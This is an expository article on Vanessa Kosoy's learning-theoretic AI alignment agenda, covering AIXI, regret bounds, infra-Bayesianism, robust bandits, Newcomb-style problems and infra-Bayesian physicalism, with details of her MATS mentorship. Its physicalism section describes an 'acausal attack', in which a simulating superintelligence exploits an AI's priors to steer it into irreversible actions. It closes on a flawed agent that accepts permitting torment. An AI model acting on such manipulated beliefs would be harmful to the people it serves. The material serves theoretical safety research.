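# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment

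## What the agenda sets out to do, and how MATS offered it

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician by training, first described it in 2018 and gave an updated account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy hopes to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, use it to define exactly what it means for an AI to be aligned with its user, and then prove that a particular design meets that definition. The name refers to the agenda's main tools, statistical and computational learning theory, which study how much data and computing time a learner needs to perform well.

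Kosoy came to AI alignment from the software industry, where she had worked for years, mostly on computer vision, after a bachelor's degree in mathematics. She told Will Petillo, in an interview for the series *Guardians of Alignment*, that she got interested after stumbling on work about general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. At the time of the MATS stream she was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. Kosoy explained that MIRI funded her but did not employ her. She was also on the board of ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. By May 2026 she was research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and a PhD student at the Technion in Israel, and her research was the same for all three. She has since joined the senior editorial board of Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed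 journal.

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consisted of only Kosoy and Alex Appel when Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked donors to pay for a third researcher. The request raised no money. In the year before the request, the two had spent about 400,000 US dollars from five funders, including MIRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Why a theory, and why of agents

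Kosoy defines an agent as any system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. Humans are agents by this definition, and aliens would be too. Many AI systems are not, but the catastrophes that worry Kosoy come from those that are, because they would plan well towards goals that people do not share. She expects the remedy to be an agent too. If somebody can eventually build a dangerous superintelligence, an AI that is merely harmless will not be enough, and humanity will need aligned systems strong enough to defend it.

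Kosoy thinks that engineers working by trial and error will achieve capability well before alignment. Evolution is a crude search, yet it produced the human brain, because an open-ended world rewards competence. No similar reward steers a search towards human values, which are a narrow target and partly an accident of one planet's history. Kosoy takes this asymmetry from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher.

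Experiments have a related limit. A test shows how one system behaved under the conditions of the test. Extending the result to a larger model, a new architecture or a new domain requires some reason to think that the features that mattered will stay the same, and a theory should provide that reason. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy gives the example of large language models. Developers train them to imitate people, but a defensive system would have to plan better than any person, and she finds it "extremely unclear" whether good behaviour would carry over. Still, she thinks experiments combined with theory can support extrapolation, even where the theory yields no numbers by itself.

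The agenda aims for a theory that could do for alignment what proofs do for cryptography. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure within a mathematical model. They show that nobody can read the message if a certain computing problem is hard and attackers can do only what the model allows. The real system may still fail, for instance because someone uses a birthday as a password. But the proof reduces the question of security to whether its assumptions hold, and people can examine those one at a time. Without a proof, the case for security rests on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. For an AI design, checking the assumptions might take physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. The analogy is imperfect because cryptographers already have working definitions of "secure", and the agenda has yet to produce a definition of "aligned".

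Kosoy also expects a more modest benefit. A vocabulary for agents should help people reason better about them even without calculating anything, just as knowing what heat, work and entropy are helps an engineer reason better about engines.

Her boldest claim is that every fundamental question about agency bears on alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives this argument as a general answer to people who ask what one of its subproblems has to do with alignment. If we don't understand some basic aspect of intelligent agency, any AI we build will either lack it or have it for reasons we can't explain. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because a large effect that the designers never accounted for is likely to make them miss a small target. Both conclusions are only probable. Someone who thinks a less than complete agent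 could do useful protective work will reject the first, and the second depends entirely on the target being small.

In 2023 Kosoy was much less sure that the theory could be ready in time than she was of the approach. MIRI had turned to policy work in the belief that too little time remained for theory, but Kosoy disagreed. In the interview, which was online by May 2024, she estimated that AI that threatens human survival was several decades away, a later date than many of her colleagues gave. She argued that laws to slow development would only give theorists more time, which they would then have to use.

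### AIXI and regret

The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and AIXI takes a few definitions to state.

A policy specifies the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of actions and observations. An environment specifies, for every history, the probabilities of what the agent observes next, including a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment before any data arrive. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that predicted the data well.

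Occam's razor suggests a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and Kolmogorov complexity is a way to measure simplicity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because no program much shorter than the record prints it. Switching to a different universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

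The Solomonoff prior gives each program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to write down therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20, and the longer one can overtake it only by predicting the data better. AIXI is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. No computer can run AIXI, because no program computes $K$ for every input. Kosoy treats it as a toy model whose defects are worth studying.

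AIXI is defined to do best on average across all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity. But an agent acts in only one world, and a good average guarantees little about its performance there. Learning theorists measure that performance by regret, which is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start.

Suppose an agent has 100 presses to divide between two buttons. One button pays a point with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, and the agent does not know which is which. With that knowledge it would press the better button every time and expect 80 points. A learner might instead press each button ten times and then stay with whichever has paid more. On average it collects 8 + 5 points during the trial, and then 64 from the remaining eighty presses if it has picked the right button. That makes 77, a regret of about 3. Over 10,000 presses the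 regret would still be about 3, which hardly matters at that length. (Sometimes the trial misleads, and the learner then loses 0.3 points on every later press. Good algorithms therefore keep testing, and their regret does grow, only more slowly than the number of presses.)

A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss that holds in every environment the learner considers (the hypothesis class). If the bound divided by the number of steps approaches zero, the agent learns in the sense that, whichever hypothesis is true, it eventually does about as well as if it had known.

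AIXI satisfies no such bound over its own class, and Kosoy shows why with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever, and action B leads to a state that gives nothing forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent's first action is irreversible, and it must choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. An agent that picks A with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)T$ points on average over $T$ steps in the first environment and $pT$ in the second, so in at least one of them it loses half or more of the available points. Kosoy calls irreversible transitions of this kind traps.

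Even in environments without traps, no regret bound can depend only modestly on how complex the environment is and how long it takes to get around in it. For example, a terminal might reward the agent only for typing the correct password of $n$ binary digits, and start over after each wrong attempt. This environment is simple to describe, and an agent that knows the password gets its reward in $n$ keystrokes. But an agent that doesn't know the password has to search for it, and for $n = 40$ it should expect to make more than 500 billion attempts.

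### Five gaps in AIXI

Kosoy sorts the weaknesses of AIXI into five problems, and the foundational part of the agenda consists of attempts to solve them.

1. *Limited computation.* Restricting AIXI's prior to fast programs usually gives an agent that is computable and still hopelessly slow. The priors for which efficient algorithms do exist, such as small worlds in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, exclude traps and are too poor to describe reality.
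2. *Guarantees for the actual environment.* Kosoy wants regret bounds, or something like them, that cope with traps and with password games. They must also survive nonrealizability, the situation in which the true environment is not in the hypothesis class at all.
3. *Values about things not observed.* AIXI's reward depends on what it directly observes. People care about how many others suffer from malaria, a quantity that none of them observes.
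4. *The privileged viewpoint.* AIXI counts a hypothesis as simple if it gives a short description of the agent's own inputs and outputs. Physicists call a theory simple because of its equations for particles and fields, and the same theory rewritten as a prediction of colours on somebody's retina would be horribly complicated.
5. *Recognising agents in the world.* AIXI is an answer to the question of what an ideal agent does, given a goal. Alignment also needs the reverse: to look at a human, or at a program that arose by accident during training, and work out how far it is an agent and what it is after.

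The list omits a common complaint about AIXI, that it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage derive this rule from a few plausible assumptions, which critics often attack individually. Kosoy counts the theorems as evidence for the rule but gives more weight to how much successful theory uses it, from control theory to game theory.

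The list also shows that the agenda is broader than infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Appel of agents whose hypotheses are never exactly right. Kosoy complained in 2023 that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda. The theory began as a response to nonrealizability, one part of the second problem, and other tools in the agenda build on it. CORAL also works on metacognitive agents, an extension of reinforcement learning theory that should cover symbolic reasoning and the handling of traps. It also works on a theory of how learners exploit the fact that regularities in the world are made of smaller ones.

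### The stream at MATS

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs people entering AI safety research with established mentors. Its *Agent Foundations* page listed Kosoy as the only mentor and the learning-theoretic agenda as the only project. "Agent foundations" is the broader name for attempts to define mathematically what an agent is, including MIRI's earlier work on proof-based models.

Kosoy wanted applicants who had proved difficult original theorems and could make vague ideas rigorous. They needed to know the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis, with extra credit for subjects such as computational complexity, game theory and category theory. They also had to solve a set of mathematical problems. Participants could expect a one-hour group video call each week, answers on Slack usually within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts.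 For criticism, MATS pointed applicants to "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism", which, judging by its title, addresses one part of the agenda.

The stream ran in the Winter 2023-24 cohort. Kosoy joined at the last moment. She was not among the mentors in the original MATS call, which opened for applications on October 20, 2023, and she advertised the stream on October 31. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, lists her among seven mentors who had returned from an earlier round. Across all streams, 63 of 429 applicants got a place, and acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Research in Berkeley began on January 8, 2024, so the cohort is also called Winter 2024. Kosoy used that name in October 2024 when she published the lectures she had recorded for her scholars. MATS credits one scholar in the cohort, Ali Cataltepe, with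 a paper written jointly with her.

There is no comparable evidence for a second 2024 cohort. That spring, MATS listed 24 mentors for Summer 2024, and Kosoy was not among them. Her absence is weak evidence either way, because the list was incomplete. It also omitted Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, under whom Rapoport worked that summer, according to MATS's profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*.

*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) describes Kosoy's plan to run her own summer programme for two to four people. She then dropped the plan for lack of funding and sent applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship, where she signed up to mentor in summer 2026.

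## Infra-Bayesianism: beliefs and decisions when no hypothesis is exactly true

Most guarantees in learning theory assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. Infra-Bayesianism drops this assumption. Its hypotheses may specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

### Why the truth is missing from the hypothesis class

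Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game many times. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes it belongs to some class $H$ and tries to have low regret against everything in $H$. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) use this example in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* to explain the grain of truth problem. A strategy that can learn to do well against every member of $H$ may be more complicated than any member. For example, if $H$ consists of the strategies that react only to the last ten moves, Alice needs a longer memory than that to work out which one Bob is using. Her strategy is then outside $H$, which violates Bob's assumption. Enlarging the class doesn't help by itself, because its learners get more complicated too. Nobody has yet found a natural and general class that contains its own learners, though there has been some progress with reflective oracles, hypothetical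 devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

A single agent has a similar problem modeling the world around it. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can perform. An exact description of the world would have to cover the agent's own hardware and everything else. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that self-improvement raises the same difficulty, because an agent that reflects on itself cannot have a perfect model of itself.

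A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner need not be able to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its own test case can tell which one it faces by submitting a network of $n$ points with every pair linked. The first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1. The reply was that such examples are contrived. To justify assuming realizability, someone would have to specify a class that is feasible to learn and also happens to contain an exact description of the universe.

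A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the true probabilities if the truth has positive prior probability and the agent keeps to the same policy. The guarantee does not apply if the truth has zero prior probability. Gelb gives the example of a learner who assumes a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, this learner gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles near one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If it produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run, no matter how much data it has seen.

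### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

The remedy comes from an older field called imprecise probability, which represents beliefs with credal sets. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls has at most 25 red ones can represent this knowledge as the set of all distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 0.25, without treating any of them as more likely than the others. This kind of uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

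The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ under a credal set $C$ is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it:

$$\underline{E}_C[f]=\min_{P\in C}E_P[f].$$

Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Suppose action A has an expected payoff of 0.5, and action B's could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Their lower expectations are 0.5 and 0.4, so the agent chooses A. A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the interval would value B at 0.65 and choose it instead.

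Gelb describes a bet in which the caution prevents a loss. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions each have a 50% chance of "yes". Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the people who bet on them, picks one of the questions and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer doesn't influence the facts, so the bet looks favourable and he accepts. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one that he gets wrong, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. She refuses because betting has a negative lower expectation and refusing has a lower expectation of zero.

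Infra-Bayesian agents hold many hypotheses, each with its own credal sets, and learn which of them fit. For example, one hypothesis sets a low upper bound on the chance of a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and experience supports it. The agent then applies the maximin rule only to what remains uncertain under that hypothesis. If it applied the rule to everything it did not know, it would have to plan for the stroke.

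In the example of the two actions, another hypothesis might put the doubtful action's average payoff between 0.7 and 0.9. To keep its regret low, an agent has to try the action often enough to test this. It keeps taking the action if the average stays at 0.7 or above, but rejects the hypothesis and returns to the steady action if the average drops well below that. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each is only a partial description. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

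### Updating without dropping the plan

Credal sets are enough for a single choice, but an agent that acts, observes and acts again also has to update its beliefs. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, can make the agent abandon its earlier plans.

Suppose a light will turn green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3. The credal set consists of two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. If the light turns red, the agent has no choice to make and receives 1 under P and 0 under Q. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a safe action, worth 0.5 under both distributions, and a risky one, worth 0.2 under P and 0.9 under Q.

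| Plan for green | Expected total under P | Expected total under Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Risky | 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Beforehand, the agent should plan to take the risky action if the light turns green. But if the agent sees green, conditions P and Q separately and ignores red, the worst cases are 0.5 for the safe action and 0.2 for the risky one, so it switches to safe. Green was equally likely under P and Q, so seeing it was no evidence for either, yet the agent has reversed its plan. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

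Infra-Bayesianism prevents the reversal by storing more than a distribution in each element of a belief. An element is a pair $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a scaled measure (a probability distribution multiplied by some factor) and $b$ is a number called the offset. The element values a payoff $f$ at $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)$ is the total of $f$ weighted by $m$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule for updating on an observed event $L$ in this form:

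$$(m,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(mL,\;\; b+m((1-L)\,g)\bigr).$$

Here $L$ equals 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and $g$ is the agent's return on each complete history. The measure keeps only the observed branch, and the value of the ruled-out branches moves into the offset. Under P, 0.7 of the mass lies on green and the return on red is 1, so after the agent observes green, the element keeps mass 0.7 and gains an offset of 0.3. Q also keeps mass 0.7, but its offset stays at 0 because the return on red is 0. The risky action is still worth 0.44 under P and 0.63 under Q, as in the table, and the agent keeps its plan.

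The last step shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has lower expectation 1. Every element gets the same shift and scaling, so the agent's choices don't change. If the belief contains only P, this step removes the offset of 0.3, divides the mass by 0.7 and leaves the ordinary Bayesian posterior. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such elements that satisfies this normalisation and some technical conditions. Credal sets correspond to the case where every element has mass 1 and offset 0.

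This consistency requires the agent to know what it would have earned on branches that never happened, which may be hard to work out.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners mostly in bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and has to discover their rewards. The two buttons in the previous section are a simple case. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis $h$ assigns to each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes.

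Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as a game of $T$ rounds against an adversary. At the start the adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis $h^*$. In round $t$ the learner picks an arm $x_t$, and the adversary then picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it and collects the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. The adversary may change its choice from round to round and react to everything that has happened so far. Someone who knew $h^*$, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee an expected reward per round of

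$$V^*=\max_{x}\,\min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

and regret measures how far the learner falls short of that:

$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Bigr].$$

This is an easier standard than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight, but it allows much weaker assumptions about the world. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), which uses the setting's earlier name, gives the example of an algorithm that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights every day. Traffic depends on events around the city, and drivers adapt to earlier timings, so the outcomes do not come from a fixed distribution. A small change in timing may also have a large effect, which rules out the smoothness that adversarial methods need when there are infinitely many arms. In a toy version with three roads, residents make a constant average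 number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, and the learner has to discover that number. How they divide the trips is unpredictable, so the model lets an adversary choose it.

For a family of problems with linear structure, which includes the toy city, Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still compatible with the data. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward, plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the outcomes have narrowed the set enough, and then selects again. The bound is

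$$\tilde O\Bigl(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}+D_Z^{2}\,C\Bigr),$$

where $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. The number of arms does not appear. $R$ reflects how unevenly scaled the hypotheses are. $S$ reflects the angle at which their conditions meet the boundary of the space of outcomes, and the bound becomes useless as that angle approaches zero. Kosoy's 2024 thesis contains examples in which no power-law bound can do without $R$ or without $S$.

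No algorithm can improve on the square root, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already force regret of that order. Appel and Kosoy did improve the dependence on dimension, from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also asked, more generally, which classes of hypotheses allow an algorithm to keep regret below $T^p$ for some $p<1$. Their answer uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues. Roughly, this is the regret that a learner must accept against hypotheses it cannot yet tell apart from its current beliefs to within a precision $\varepsilon$. Such a regret bound is achievable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the learner's forecasts are good enough, but impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. The upper and lower bounds on regret leave a gap. For example,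 when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the best achievable regret is between $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the contribution from forecasting.

The forecasts come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's forecast falls outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. Another bettor wagers that the forecast rewards are too high, which keeps the forecasts from becoming too optimistic.

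Appel and Kosoy extend the results to reinforcement learning in episodes by treating a whole policy as a single arm. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with that number to the power 2/3. Because every episode starts afresh, this does not solve the problem of traps. The bounds also do not limit the learner's computing time, and a polynomial-time learner for a special case appeared only in October 2026.

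### A first implementation

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Paul Rapoport, the former MATS scholar, mentored the project. The agent stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, which is enough because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. It combines hypotheses by weighted average where it has probabilities for them and by union where the uncertainty is Knightian. At each step it compares a list of candidate policies by their lower expectations and draws an action from the best one.

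When the belief had one element, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits. In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities in every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of reward. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but their priors put all the probability on a single corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the same choice as the infra-Bayesian rule.

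In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm was a trap that sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points instead. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for the arms but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also had a prior for whether the world was risky, which was either correct or badly wrong. One version of the Bayesian agent was greedy and always took the action with the highest expected value. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

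| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
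| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. Its advantage was protection against a wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds this protection raised its median regret to about a hundred times the greedy agent's. The test also provides little evidence about nonrealizability, since the Bayesian agents had the true kind of world among their hypotheses and merely gave it too little weight. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one step to the next. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is much worse than the square-root bounds.

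### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in only if it predicted you would take the opaque box alone. Causal decision theory, which evaluates acts only by their effects, recommends taking both because the contents can no longer change. If the predictor is reliable, people who follow that advice leave with $1,000.

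Ordinary reinforcement learning can't naturally express Newcomb's problem, because the environment responds to the agent's policy, not just its actions. An infra-Bayesian belief can contain one environment for each possible forecast and leave open which of them is real. In the original version of the theory, an environment gives infinite reward if the agent's action contradicts the forecast built into it. The worst case therefore never involves a wrong forecast, so it is a million for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in the series that begins with Gelb's, replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. A branch in which action and forecast disagree is treated as a logical contradiction and loses all its probability, so it adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, and an adversary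 trying to raise that loss gains nothing from it.

An obvious objection is that the modeller has built the answer into this device. Stipulating that mismatches do not count already ties the choice to the forecast, so the agent only has to compare a million with 1,000. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, reaches the same answer by giving wrong forecasts a probability of zero. The test by Aryal and colleagues does not answer the objection, because their agent knew the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs from the start and had nothing to learn. It took one box whenever the accuracy exceeded the break-even point of 55%.

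The two theories agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for 100 dollars if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you receive 10,000 dollars, but only if the predictor expects you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns an average of 4,950 dollars, but once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it evaluates the whole policy, including the tails branch that did not happen.

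The more important reply is that the agent can learn to take one box. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, which draws on a lecture and comments by Kosoy, the agent faces the problem repeatedly, and the predictor is one hypothesis among others. If the agent's hypothesis class includes the predictor, the agent can have low regret only by converging on one box. This answers much of the objection. A designer must still supply a class that includes predictors, but every learner needs a hypothesis class, and nobody has to tell the agent which hypothesis applies.

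The device fails in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take it alone on seeing it full. An agent with that policy should get the million. But its belief also contains an environment in which the predictor expects the opposite and leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so it never contradicts the forecast and the device is never triggered. The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty large box, and the best response to that is to take both boxes and collect 1,000 dollars.

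The proposed boundary is a condition called pseudocausality. It requires an optimal policy that differs from every worse policy in at least one situation that arises under the worse policy. The transparent version violates this, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full. Where the condition holds, the loss the agent can guarantee provably converges to the best possible loss for the problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

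Small errors by the predictor also fix the transparent version. Suppose the predictor fills the large box with probability $\varepsilon$ even when it expects the agent to take both. A false forecast can then be exposed in any episode, and the probability that it goes undetected for $n$ episodes is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is below 1% after 500 episodes, and the payoff the agent can guarantee approaches a million per episode. The failure can still matter with real predictors, even though they make mistakes, because the guarantee takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes to build up. An agent that meets a very accurate predictor only a few times gets little benefit from it.

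## Physicalism, agency and a formal definition of alignment

AIXI looks for the shortest description of its own inputs, and the laws of physics alone do not describe them. To predict what a particular camera will record, a program also needs a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the universe and translates particles or fields into pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) suspect that the bridge rule takes more bits to specify than the laws.

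Kosoy and Appel argue that an extra kilobyte of description matters even if it delays learning by only about a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions, because a single mistake can be irreversible. For practical algorithms, the delay can also be far longer, as in the password game. The extra length also favours certain false hypotheses. Suppose Mu, a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe, wants to influence ours and simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa. Mu can place the simulation somewhere easy to describe, which shortens the bridge rule. If this makes the hypothesis that Kappa is in the simulation 100 bits shorter than the true one, Kappa starts out considering it $2^{100}$ times as likely, and no observation changes the ratio while the simulation matches reality. The false hypothesis can then predict a departure from reality at a moment that suits Mu, and Kappa may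 do something irreversible in Mu's favour. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, devised this "acausal attack", and it led Kosoy to treat the agent's privileged viewpoint as a separate problem.

The problem also has less exotic symptoms. The hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel goes black is a short addition to a theory about pixels, so AIXI should be seriously unsure what happens when someone covers its camera with a towel. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot favour evolution for explaining how agents like it came to exist.

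### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, describes the world without including the agent's inputs. A hypothesis in IBP is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. These results are mathematically determined, but no agent knows them all in advance, so an agent needs beliefs about them too.

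Let $\gamma$ be a complete list of results, one for each computation under consideration. One such list gives $7\times 9$ as 63, and another gives it as 42. If somebody types $7\times 9$ into a working calculator, the display depends on which list is correct. An operation called the bridge transform uses such dependencies to find the set $\alpha$ of all lists consistent with the physical facts. If every list in $\alpha$ gives 63, the universe has run the computation. If some give 63 and others 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

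Suppose, as an intermediate case, that a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions share 0.2 of their probability on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark". The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe has not run the program. The transform only works this way if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. With a single probability distribution, nearly every program would count as running.

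The agent locates itself in the world in the same way, because its source code is one of the computations. It needs no bridge rule, and a hypothesis may contain zero, one or several copies of it. Its choices matter only under hypotheses in which it exists, so hypotheses that explain its existence have more influence on its decisions. Covering the camera with a towel no longer casts doubt on the laws of physics, because a law that mentioned one particular camera would be very long. Kosoy and Appel concede that acausal attacks remain possible, but they expect the malign hypotheses to lose their overwhelming advantage.

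Values are also defined over computations. The agent's loss function, which measures how bad things are, depends on the results $\gamma$ and on the set $\alpha$. The agent can therefore care about a malaria patient it never observes, provided the universe runs the computations that make up the patient's mind. All agents' loss functions have the same domain, so it is clear what it means for two agents to have the same values. An agent that learns chemistry can also keep caring about humans without first working out what "human" means in a world of atoms.

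Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) relies on the contested philosophical claim that everything valuable depends only on which computations run. David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy at MATS, is uncomfortable with this claim because an IBP agent could run the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart on different computers, and to some extent out of order, without considering anything lost.

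### The monotonicity principle

In the original framework, the bridge transform could establish that the universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason was that a closer look at the world might always reveal small-scale processes that depend on further computations. But because the transform can't rule computations out, an agent that plans for the worst case will assume that anything it dislikes is already happening out of sight.

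Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 if the universe runs a person's torment, and a loss of 1 if it does not run the enjoyment of an ice cream. Somebody offers the ice cream if the agent permits the torment. If the agent refuses, the worst case is that the torment is running somewhere anyway and the enjoyment isn't, for a loss of 11. If it accepts, both are running and the loss is 10, so it accepts.

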